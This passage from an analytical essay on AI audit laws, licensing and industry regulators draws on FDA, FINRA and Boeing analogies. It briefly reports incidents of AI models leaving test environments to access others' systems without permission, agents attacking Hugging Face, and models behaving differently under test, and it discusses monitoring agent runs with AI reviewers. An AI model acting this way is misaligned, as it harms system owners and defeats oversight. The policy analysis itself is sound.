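Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* describes two laws on AI auditing that California legislators passed in 2026 to work together. SB 813 provides for the state's Government Operations Agency to convene working groups that will set standards and procedures for "independent verification organisations", bodies that check whether a developer follows the law and its own safety rules. AB 1405 creates a public register of AI auditors and forbids anyone not on it from offering or conducting an AI audit.

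A register would help regulators find auditors and exclude those who do poor work. However, SB 53 does not require a frontier developer to hire an auditor, so a company could ignore the register and the state would learn nothing from it. If California defined an audit broadly, the ban on unregistered audits could also cover academics who test public models without the developer's permission. These academics have produced useful findings, and they may not want to register as auditors before publishing.

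Virginia's HB 797 directs a legislative commission to recommend how the state should license verification organisations. Transparency Coalition, which supports such laws and advised legislators on several of them, expects a bill in early 2027. If each state writes its own standards, a developer may need several audits of the same model. Illinois has provided an alternative by accepting compliance with a federal law, regulation or guidance document that its emergency management agency considers substantially equivalent.

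The United States has no federal law of this kind yet. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill from the California Republican Jay Obernolte, would give the federal government oversight of how companies develop and deploy frontier AI. Its full name refers to transparency, independent evaluation and reporting. Its prospects looked poor in the autumn, when Duball said that Congress was at an impasse and that President Trump still opposed federal legislation.

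### The White House accord

Instead of a law, the administration obtained a promise. On September 29, 2026, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. The text, much of which appears in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026), sets out four layers of control:

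1. The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and ensures that they do not hack or enter systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended".
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all these people and makes sure that the company acts on them.

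The promise about hacking followed a series of incidents at three of the signatories. Mascellino (2026) writes in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that Anthropic alone had reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from within tests and accessed other organisations' systems without permission.

The phrase "operating as intended" limits what the auditor has to judge, because the company decides what it intends. Two weeks before the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI's staff let a flagged test continue, yet an auditor could have found every part of the process operating as intended. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, criticizes more broadly the fact that companies can still define the scope and scale of their own oversight.

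Two companies could also keep the same promise in different ways. Desai mentions a new joint service from the AICPA, a professional body for accountants, and AIUC, a private company that certifies AI agents. The service combines SOC 2, a common examination of a company's security controls, with quarterly technical tests of the company's AI agents. One company might buy a service like this, while another might give evaluators continuing access to its internal work, as Anthropic does with METR. The accord does not specify which approach companies should take.

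In December the companies agreed on deadlines with a government task force chaired by the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists them. By December 31, each company will form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By January 31, 2027, it will have minimum internal standards for those controls and will aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance. There is no deadline for finishing an audit, so a company could meet every deadline without ever receiving an auditor's report.

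Even if the auditor finishes the report, nobody outside the company has to see it, because none of the four layers requires publication or a copy for the government. The board committee might well have heard about the warnings at OpenAI, which SB 53 does not guarantee, and directors can dismiss executives. But directors owe their duties to the company and might decide that the public does not need to know.

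Trump called the accord "morally binding", and the administration announced no means of enforcing it. The Federal Trade Commission can sometimes sue companies that mislead the public about their practices, so a company that falsely claimed to have kept the promise could face legal consequences. However, Duball notes that Trump left the commission out when he named the agencies that would handle misuse of AI. Trump also told reporters that it was very hard for an outsider to get into such complex models. This is close to the second premise of the argument for purpose-built oversight, but Trump concluded that companies should police themselves.

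The accord has some advantages over the state laws. It brings in outside auditors a year before Illinois requires them, and it applies to companies' operations everywhere. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to establish standards, which might give Illinois's auditors better standards to work with in 2028. The text leaves open the possibility of turning the four layers into law, as Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) report in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. Lawmakers will learn little about which audit methods work, though, unless companies voluntarily publish their first audits.

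### The case for starting light

Cost is a weak reason to exempt the largest developers, though people who favour light rules usually cite it, along with uncertainty. The smallest company that these laws treat as large has $500 million in revenue, so even a million-dollar audit would cost it 0.2% of revenue. The cost argument is more convincing for small developers. Desai warns that they may be unable to take part if assurance is too expensive, and recommends requirements that match the risk.

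The shortage of auditors is a better reason to delay the audits. The law firm Latham & Watkins expects few candidates to qualify in Illinois at first, because financial auditors may lack expertise in AI safety, while AI researchers may lack audit experience or independence. If the state had required audits immediately, developers would have had to hire whoever was available, and weak audits might have given customers false confidence. The delay until 2028 helps only if people use the time to train auditors and test their methods.

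A calculation with invented figures shows what the argument from uncertainty depends on. Suppose a strict rule would cost $100 million a year and has a 40% chance of preventing $300 million of harm a year, but otherwise prevents nothing. If the state adopts the rule now and can never repeal it, the expected net benefit is $20 million a year, or $200 million over ten years.

Now suppose the state first spends two years on a disclosure law that costs $10 million a year. It then knows whether the strict rule would work, and adopts it only if it would. The average value over ten years rises to $620 million because the state avoids eight years of paying for a useless rule, so starting with the disclosure law is much better in this case.

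If developers comply with the disclosure law without revealing anything useful, the state learns nothing in two years. Starting with a light law is then worth only $140 million, less than adopting the strict rule immediately. Lawmakers who want to learn before they regulate therefore have particular reason to insist on informative disclosures, because vague frameworks and heavily redacted reports undermine the main argument for a light law.

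The comparison also changes if the state can repeal a strict rule that fails. If two years of strict regulation would reveal as much as two years of disclosure, the state could adopt the strict rule now, repeal it if it proved useless, and gain $680 million on average. Audits also produce evidence, probably better evidence than companies' own reports. Repealing a law is often difficult once companies and agencies have adapted to it, but legislators could make an audit requirement expire after a few years unless they voted to renew it.

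Finally, waiting two years may be dangerous. If there is a 1% chance of a $100 billion disaster during that time, and the strict rule would halve that chance, waiting adds an expected loss of $500 million. That is more than the $420 million gained by starting with a light rule in the most favourable case. Nobody has reliable figures for the chance of such a disaster or how much audits would reduce it, so people who accept the rest of this reasoning can still disagree about when to begin.

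## Licensing, private regulators and industry bodies

Under the laws in Illinois and California, a developer can release a model first and answer questions about it later. Stricter proposals would make the developer wait until a government agency, a private regulator that the developer hires, or an industry-funded body has judged the model safe enough. Each would start at a disadvantage because the developer knows far more about its model than any outsider does.

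In *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (2023), Guha, Lawrence and colleagues examined whether engineers agree on methods for carrying out four common proposals for regulating AI (technical feasibility) and whether the government has the capacity to run them (institutional feasibility). They found difficulties of both kinds with every proposal.

| Tool | Technical difficulty | Institutional difficulty | Possible side effect |
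|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Companies may be unable to collect the information | Agencies need experts to identify and verify what matters | Heavy burdens on some companies, for little benefit |
| Registration | The criteria may not track risk | Large numbers of models, evasion, several agencies to coordinate | Less independent evaluation |
| Licensing | One standard has to fit every use of a model | Supervision and enforcement | Protection of established companies from competition |
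| Auditing | Few criteria are both uniform and practical | Keeping auditors independent | High cost, though audits can be effective |

Guha and colleagues also warn that a rule may regulate the wrong thing. If a government wants to stop terrorists from making a pathogen, it may achieve more by controlling laboratories and raw materials than by licensing language models, which people can copy. This argument is weaker for cyberattacks, because an AI agent that breaks into a server needs no laboratory. Guha and colleagues advise against creating an AI super-agency and prefer adverse-event reporting and better oversight of outside auditors. They also observed that no US agency was well placed to audit AI systems. This is a problem for licensing too, because a licensing agency has to judge the evidence it receives.

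### Approval on the drug model

In 1937 an American company sold a medicine called Elixir Sulfanilamide without testing whether its solvent was poisonous, and more than 100 people died. The government could seize the remaining bottles only because the medicine was mislabeled, since an "elixir" was supposed to contain alcohol and this one did not. Congress responded in 1938 by requiring companies to submit evidence of safety before they sold a new drug. In 1962, after thalidomide had caused birth defects in thousands of children, mostly outside the United States, Congress also required proof that a drug works.

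Approval by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) now usually goes as follows:

1. The company tests the drug in the laboratory and on animals, then sends the FDA the results and a plan for human trials. The FDA has 30 days to stop the trials from starting.
2. The company tests the drug on people, usually in three phases that grow from a few dozen volunteers to several thousand.
3. FDA staff review the results. They can reanalyse the data and inspect the trial sites and the factory.
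4. The FDA either approves the drug for particular uses or explains what is missing.
5. After approval, the company must report side effects, and the FDA can demand new warnings or further studies.

The drug company pays for the trials and usually pays the FDA a fee of more than $4 million to review them. Missing evidence counts against the company, as it does in a safety case, and the FDA can keep an unproven drug off the market without winning a lawsuit.

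Delaying a model's release is also a powerful sanction. Anthropic's revenue was about $185 million a day in the third quarter of 2026. If holding back one model cost the company 1% of that, one day's delay would cost more than California's largest penalty for a violation.

The comparison works well for the melanoma app, which has one purpose and a measurable error rate. It works less well for a frontier model, partly because it is unclear what the agency would approve. The FDA approves a drug for stated uses, but a general-purpose model may write poetry for one customer and operate a bank's software for another. Even if the developer listed the approved uses, customers would soon find others.

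Models also change much faster than drugs. The FDA has an easier route for many medical devices, whose makers need only show that a device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale. This avoids much repeated testing, but small differences can matter. In 2010 DePuy recalled its ASR hip implants, which about 93,000 people worldwide had received. The version sold in the United States had come through this route without a clinical trial. An AI developer could similarly describe each new model as a small change to the last. The FDA now lets makers of AI medical devices get approval in advance for specified changes, such as retraining on new images. A frontier developer would find it harder to specify its changes because it often discovers a model's new abilities only after training.

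The FDA also approves drugs without knowing all their rare harms. A trial in which 3,000 patients suffer no liver failure cannot rule out a risk of one in 1,000, for the same reason that 3,000 clean tests could not show that the bank's agent was safe. The FDA can accept this uncertainty because side effects harm patients one at a time, and doctors can stop prescribing the drug. With an AI model, however, the first reported harm might be a catastrophe that the model helped someone cause. And once a developer has published a model's parameters for download, no one can recall it.

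An untested drug does little harm while it stays in a laboratory, but an AI model can do harm before it is released. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face before OpenAI had released the model mainly responsible, so a licensing law that applied only at release would not have covered the attack. Unlike a drug, a model may also behave differently when it is being tested.

Some people in the industry nevertheless want approval before release. In June 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed compulsory outside audits of models above a computing threshold, as Coin Insider reported. The audits would cover cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, and the government would be able to block or reverse a release. Amodei based the proposal on aviation regulation rather than medical regulation.

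### How a voluntary review became a condition of release

The United States has no licensing law for AI, but in 2026 its government began to decide when some models could go on sale. An executive order of June 2, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, required officials to create a classified test of models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are powerful enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, whom they can choose together with officials.

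The order says that its section on frontier models does not authorise compulsory licensing. Just Security pointed out that the administration would have needed an existing statute or a new one from Congress to create a licensing system lawfully. According to Lawfare, an earlier draft had allowed 90 days of access, and critics had worried that voluntary review could become licensing. The final order also gave the work to security agencies rather than to the civilian office that had been testing frontier models.

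Ten days later, the Commerce Department used export controls against Anthropic's two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The directive, quoted in Froman's *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance*, covered "any foreign national, whether inside or outside the United States", including Anthropic's own employees. The company could not check users' nationality in real time, so it shut both models down for everyone, according to *Why Washington’s AI Export Control Couldn’t Hold* (2026). The government lifted the controls nearly three weeks later, after Anthropic agreed to extra safeguards. In *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (Egan, 2026), a former government lawyer called the controls unprecedented.

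OpenAI also had to wait for approval. On June 26 it released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, saying the government had asked it to, and officials approved a broad launch on July 8. In the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Adam Conner argues that the steps together amounted to licensing, though no single one did, because OpenAI had just seen what happened to Anthropic. Conner kept this description in *The Many Open Questions* (2026), published by Lawfare in October, and asked which models the system covers. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) had reached much the same conclusion in June, so the administration's usual opponents are not the only ones who hold this view.

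Two cases in one month are weak evidence of a lasting system, but Conner seems right about the incentives. A developer that has seen a rival lose its best products overnight will probably ask the government before it launches. The government also got results quickly. Anthropic added safeguards within three weeks, whereas the Belfer Center's researchers found no specific public response to most of the serious findings they studied.

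However, a large penalty improves safety only if it falls more often on unsafe models than on safe ones. Outsiders cannot tell whether this one does, because they do not know what standard the officials applied. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* described the result as an arbitrary system that acts after the fact, and suggested that the administration might be continuing a feud with Anthropic. If companies believe this, they will put more effort into pleasing officials than into safety.

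### To whom is a secret framework accountable?

The administration finished the voluntary framework by its August deadline but would not say what it contained or who had seen it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). In September, Stan reported that a coalition from the left and right wanted it published, and that open-source developers had largely missed the preview that big companies received (2026, *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*). This advantage for big companies is a version of the side effect that Guha and colleagues feared from licensing, because a company that knows the rules can prepare for them while a new competitor has to guess.

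The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued for the documents, seeking the framework's text, the legal authority behind it and the documents that identify the trusted partners, according to Allen's *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026). On October 30 the government refused to release any of the 30 records it had found, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026). One was the seven-page framework itself, for which the government cited exemptions that protect classified material, information that other statutes keep secret, and internal deliberations. The two sides had reached an agreement over the documents in September, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

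By Bovens's definition, the developers are accountable to the government, which can question them, judge their models and impose consequences. It is much less clear who can do the same to the government. For now, its officials answer mainly to the president. Companies that have read the framework could object, but they need officials' goodwill for their next model release. The order gives nobody a right to enforce it in court, and the main export-control statute exempts decisions made under it from most ordinary judicial review. Congress can hold hearings, and several senators have asked for information. A judge in the records case can read the documents privately and may order their release.

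As an example of how a president could abuse this, Conner says an administration could secretly name the Republican National Committee a trusted partner, with early access to the latest models before an election, and refuse the Democrats the same status. There is no evidence that this has happened, but the public would have no way of finding out if it did. The James Madison Institute had warned in May that an administration able to hold up a company's revenue could extract concessions, including over its models' output. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, argues that any licensing of models' parameters should include free-speech protections, even though it is unclear whether the parameters count as speech.

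The government has good reasons to keep part of the framework secret. Developers who knew a test's questions could train their models to pass it, and a list of successful attacks would help criminals. These reasons don't apply to the definition of a covered model, the deadline for a decision, the name of the official who makes it, or the way to appeal, so the government could publish these and keep the test questions classified. Conner accepts that a president may sometimes need power to restrict a dangerous model temporarily, and that the restriction may have been justified in Anthropic's case, but wants any such action to be subject to disclosure, court review and possibly an override by Congress.

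### Regulators that compete for clients

Rather than recruiting all the experts itself, a government could make companies hire them. Hadfield and Clark (2023), in *Regulatory Markets*, propose an industry of licensed private regulators. Applied to the bank's agent, the scheme would work as follows:

1. The government sets the outcome it wants, such as no more than one altered document in 100,000 applications.
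2. Private firms apply for licences as regulators and show that their methods can achieve this.
3. The government requires every bank that uses such an agent to buy regulation from one of the licensed firms.
4. The bank's chosen regulator writes detailed rules, monitors the agent and penalises breaches. It might connect its own software to the bank's systems and check transactions automatically.
5. Private regulators compete to do this well and cheaply, while the government supervises them.

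Unlike an auditor, a private regulator makes the rules as well as checking compliance with them. California's SB 813 creates private verification bodies, but frontier developers do not have to use them.

Hadfield and Clark want to divide the work of regulation according to who is competent to do it. They think elected governments, rather than industry committees, should decide how much risk the public should accept, because that is a political question. Private firms would handle technical questions, such as how to detect an altered payslip, because they have more reason than governments to invest in new ways of answering them. A private regulator could also operate in many countries, with a licence from each. Hadfield had ties to OpenAI and Clark to Anthropic, both frontier developers, though their scheme would add to such companies' obligations.

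Banks might choose the most lenient regulator, which would push the others to relax their rules to keep their clients. Before the 2008 financial crisis, companies that sold mortgage securities chose and paid the agencies that rated them, and the agencies gave top ratings to many securities that later collapsed. In Hadfield and Clark's scheme, the government licenses each regulator according to the outcomes it achieves and sets rules to protect the integrity of the market, a safeguard the rating agencies lacked. A regulator that attracted clients by letting them miss the target should lose its licence.

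This answer is convincing if the government can count the failures without relying on the regulator's own count. Suppose two private regulators each oversee a million applications a year. The strict one allows an average of 10 altered documents a year, which is the target, and the lenient one allows 20. If the government withdraws a licence whenever it finds 17 or more in a year, it has a 78% chance of catching the lenient regulator in any one year and only a 3% chance of punishing the strict one.

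Judging private regulators by their results fails for rare catastrophes. If a lenient regulator allowed a 1% chance of disaster each year, it would still have about a 90% chance of getting through ten years without one. Its record would look perfect, and its lower prices might have driven careful competitors out of business. The government would then have to judge the regulators' methods, which takes the expertise that the market was supposed to supply.

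How the government pays private regulators also affects their incentive to improve. Paolo Bova and colleagues modelled such a market in *Both Eyes Open* (2023). If the government rewards regulators only for catching unsafe behaviour, companies adjust their conduct to how closely the regulators look, which leaves the regulators little reason to develop better methods. In the model, it works better to reward regulators unless they miss something they should have caught. But the government then needs its own way of finding what they missed.

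### An industry body under public supervision

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed a different way to pay for expertise. His essay *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* suggested a standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that American stockbrokers must join and fund. FINRA writes and enforces rules for brokers under the supervision of a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Brokers can appeal against its decisions to the SEC and then to a federal court.

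The AI body would use benchmarks to decide which models count as frontier models. Developers would at first volunteer these models for review up to 30 days before release. Once the tests proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before it could be sold in the United States. The body would start with tests developed in consultation with the companies, then later write its own and keep them secret. It could also coordinate a slowdown in AI development if the danger became serious enough.

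Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind wanted the U.S.-led AI watchdog he proposed to be working by the end of the year, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). The administration was soon considering a similar plan, as Claims Journal reported in *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026). Officials drafted an executive order, but it had stalled by August, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*. The White House accord that followed in September left each company to hire its own auditor.

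The best argument for an industry body is that it could pay enough to hire good AI engineers. Thomas (2026), in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, estimates that a good AI engineer earns roughly $1 million a year and notes that Congress does not let civil servants earn that much. At that salary, 200 engineers would cost $200 million a year, or about 0.3% of Anthropic's annual revenue at its recent rate. Thomas would raise the money through a levy on companies that supply computing power, so that no single developer could threaten to withdraw its share.

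A private body might also be harder for a president to control. In June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled in *Trump v. Slaughter* that Congress can no longer protect the heads of independent agencies from dismissal by the president. Thomas concludes that independence now has to come from the industry body's board, whose members only the board could remove.

The main danger is that the industry will control the body it pays for. In *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader...*, Steele (2026) accepts only a narrow role for self-regulation, alongside public oversight. Thomas would give independent members a majority on the board, as FINRA does with 12 public governors and 10 from the industry. If the body failed to write an adequate rule by a deadline, the supervising agency could write one itself. Thomas also expects companies to want strict enforcement against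 their rivals.

That last expectation is less convincing for AI than for stockbrokers. FINRA has more than 3,000 member firms, so no single firm matters much. Only a handful of companies develop frontier models, and if a rule would be expensive for all of them, none has a reason to demand it. Rivalry may help most when one company is clearly behind the others, for example if it is the only one that doesn't monitor its agents' written reasoning.

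Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, go further and propose dividing the work. Only money from outside the industry would fund decisions about what "safe" means. AI companies would fund shared testing equipment, and public-interest institutions would run the evaluations. Any agreement would tie a company's funding to access to its models, including unreleased ones, so that the company could not quietly withdraw either. Nguyen and colleagues also point out that, unlike FINRA, a body with early access to every frontier model would be one of the world's most valuable targets for spies.

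Agencies can miss fraud at companies they supervise. Bernard Madoff ran a huge investment fraud for years from a company whose brokerage business was examined by FINRA and its predecessor. In a 2009 review, FINRA noted that it had no authority over the investment advice business where the fraud took place. The SEC did have that authority and had received detailed warnings, but it also missed the fraud. An AI body that tested models only before release would leave a similar gap around models that companies use internally. Hassabis's proposal mostly concerns release, but Thomas would also require internal models to pass safety tests.

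### Boeing and the 737 MAX

Aviation shows what can go wrong when a regulator relies on a company's own experts. The FAA, the US aviation regulator, must approve every new type of airliner before it can carry passengers. The agency has never had enough engineers to check every part, so it authorises some of the manufacturer's employees to check designs on its behalf. At Boeing, about 1,500 employees did this work, supervised by a few dozen FAA staff.

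The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and in some situations they tended to push its nose up. Boeing added software called MCAS to push the nose down automatically. At first the software was weak and worked only in unusual high-speed manoeuvres. Boeing later extended it to low speeds, made it about four times as strong and let it act on a single sensor. The FAA officials who decided what pilots had to learn did not know about this expansion, and they agreed that the manual did not have to mention the software.

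The FAA certified the aircraft in March 2017. In October 2018 a faulty sensor triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight in Indonesia, and the plane crashed, killing 189 people. An FAA analysis then estimated that, without a fix, the MAX could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. The agency relied on a warning to pilots while Boeing worked on the software. Just over four months after the first crash, an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed in a similar way, killing another 157 people.

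In January 2021 Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS, and agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion. A congressional investigation had also found that some Boeing employees who acted for the FAA knew of problems and did not tell the agency. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of respondents in this role said they had felt undue pressure.

The FAA had a licensing law, decades of detailed standards and the power to ground a fleet, all of which AI regulators lack. Grounding the MAX for 20 months cost Boeing around $20 billion. But the possibility of such a loss did not protect passengers, because the officials who could have grounded the plane did not know how its software had changed. Boeing's staff had found the relevant facts, but too few of those facts reached the FAA.

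Delegation is sometimes justified. The FAA had relied on manufacturers' employees for decades, and between early 2009 and January 2025 no US passenger airline had a crash that killed more than one person. An agency that refused all such help would need thousands more engineers or take years longer to approve an aircraft. Congress kept delegation when it reformed the system in December 2020, but it gave the FAA a say over which employees could act on the agency's behalf, made it illegal for managers to interfere with them, and required manufacturers to disclose more about safety-critical systems.

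An AI regulator that relied on developers' staff would face the same danger with less experience to guide it. The most relevant lesson is that a system can change after it is assessed. Reviewers had assessed a milder version of MCAS, much as an evaluator might test an AI agent before its developer gives it new tools. A licence for an AI system should therefore require the developer to report any change that makes an earlier assessment out of date, and staff who notice such a change should be able to tell the regulator directly.

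The regulator could also put its own people inside the company. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes dedicated examiners, modelled on federal oversight of large banks and nuclear plants. Government scientists and security agencies would first define levels of hazard and the safeguards that each level requires. Independent examiners would then watch decisions as companies made them. They might have heard about the unauthorised message board at OpenAI in May. But the government would need to find enough examiners, and more as the companies grew.

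### Can oversight grow more slowly than the systems?

*Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) argues that overseeing government agencies poses a similar difficulty: agencies need experts to govern complicated technology, but the more expert they become, the harder it is for courts, legislators and the public to follow what they do. Courts have responded by demanding records and reasons, which creates a new burden. A recent revision of one US air-quality limit changed a single number, but it took three years, drew 700,000 comments and needed a 200-page explanation.

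Caputo proposes that agencies use AI, and that courts defer to them when they have audited their AI tools properly. One audit of a tool can cover many decisions, so the cost of oversight could grow more slowly than the volume and complexity of agencies' work. Caputo expects this benefit but has not measured it, and is writing about government agencies rather than AI developers. But the cost of overseeing developers also needs to grow more slowly than the AI systems being checked. Otherwise, any regulator with a limited budget will eventually fall behind, whether it is a public agency, a private firm or an industry body.

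Growth in volume is the easier problem. A clean random sample of 3,000 applications is equally strong evidence whether the bank handles a million or a billion, so an examiner's costs for detecting common failures hardly need to grow. But sampling is nearly useless for detecting rare disasters. If one agent run in ten million leads to a serious break-in, a sample of 3,000 runs has about a 0.03% chance of including one.

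Finding such a run requires checking all of them, and only software can read that much. Suppose an AI reviewer reads ten million runs a year and wrongly flags one in 1,000. People then have 10,000 false alarms to check. At 100 million runs, they have 100,000, so their workload grows as fast as the number of runs. AI review meets Caputo's condition only if the false-alarm rate falls as the volume rises. A second AI reviewer could filter the alarms, but this works well only if it makes different mistakes from the first.

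Complexity is harder to keep up with than volume. An agent with 10 tools has 45 pairs that might interact badly, and an agent with 20 has 190. AI systems can test all these pairs cheaply, and better models will presumably find more of the failures. But people would still have to decide how many altered payslips the public should accept, and what to do about unexpected behaviour that no rule describes.

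The regulator must also be able to trust any AI it uses as a reviewer. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident relied on AI agents that ran on one of the models involved in the attack. A regulator that rents its AI reviewer from the company it regulates has a more serious conflict of interest than an auditor who depends on that company for fees, because the company may be able to change the reviewer. Using models from several developers would reduce this risk, although models trained on similar data may miss the same problems.

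A regulator could test whether AI-assisted checking is keeping up by planting known breaches among the records of real agent runs each year. It would measure what share the reviewers caught and how many hours of human work they needed per million runs. If the hours per million runs fell while the detection rate held steady, the human work of oversight would be growing more slowly than the number of runs. To test whether checking was also keeping pace with complexity, the regulator would have to make the planted breaches harder to detect as the agents became more capable.
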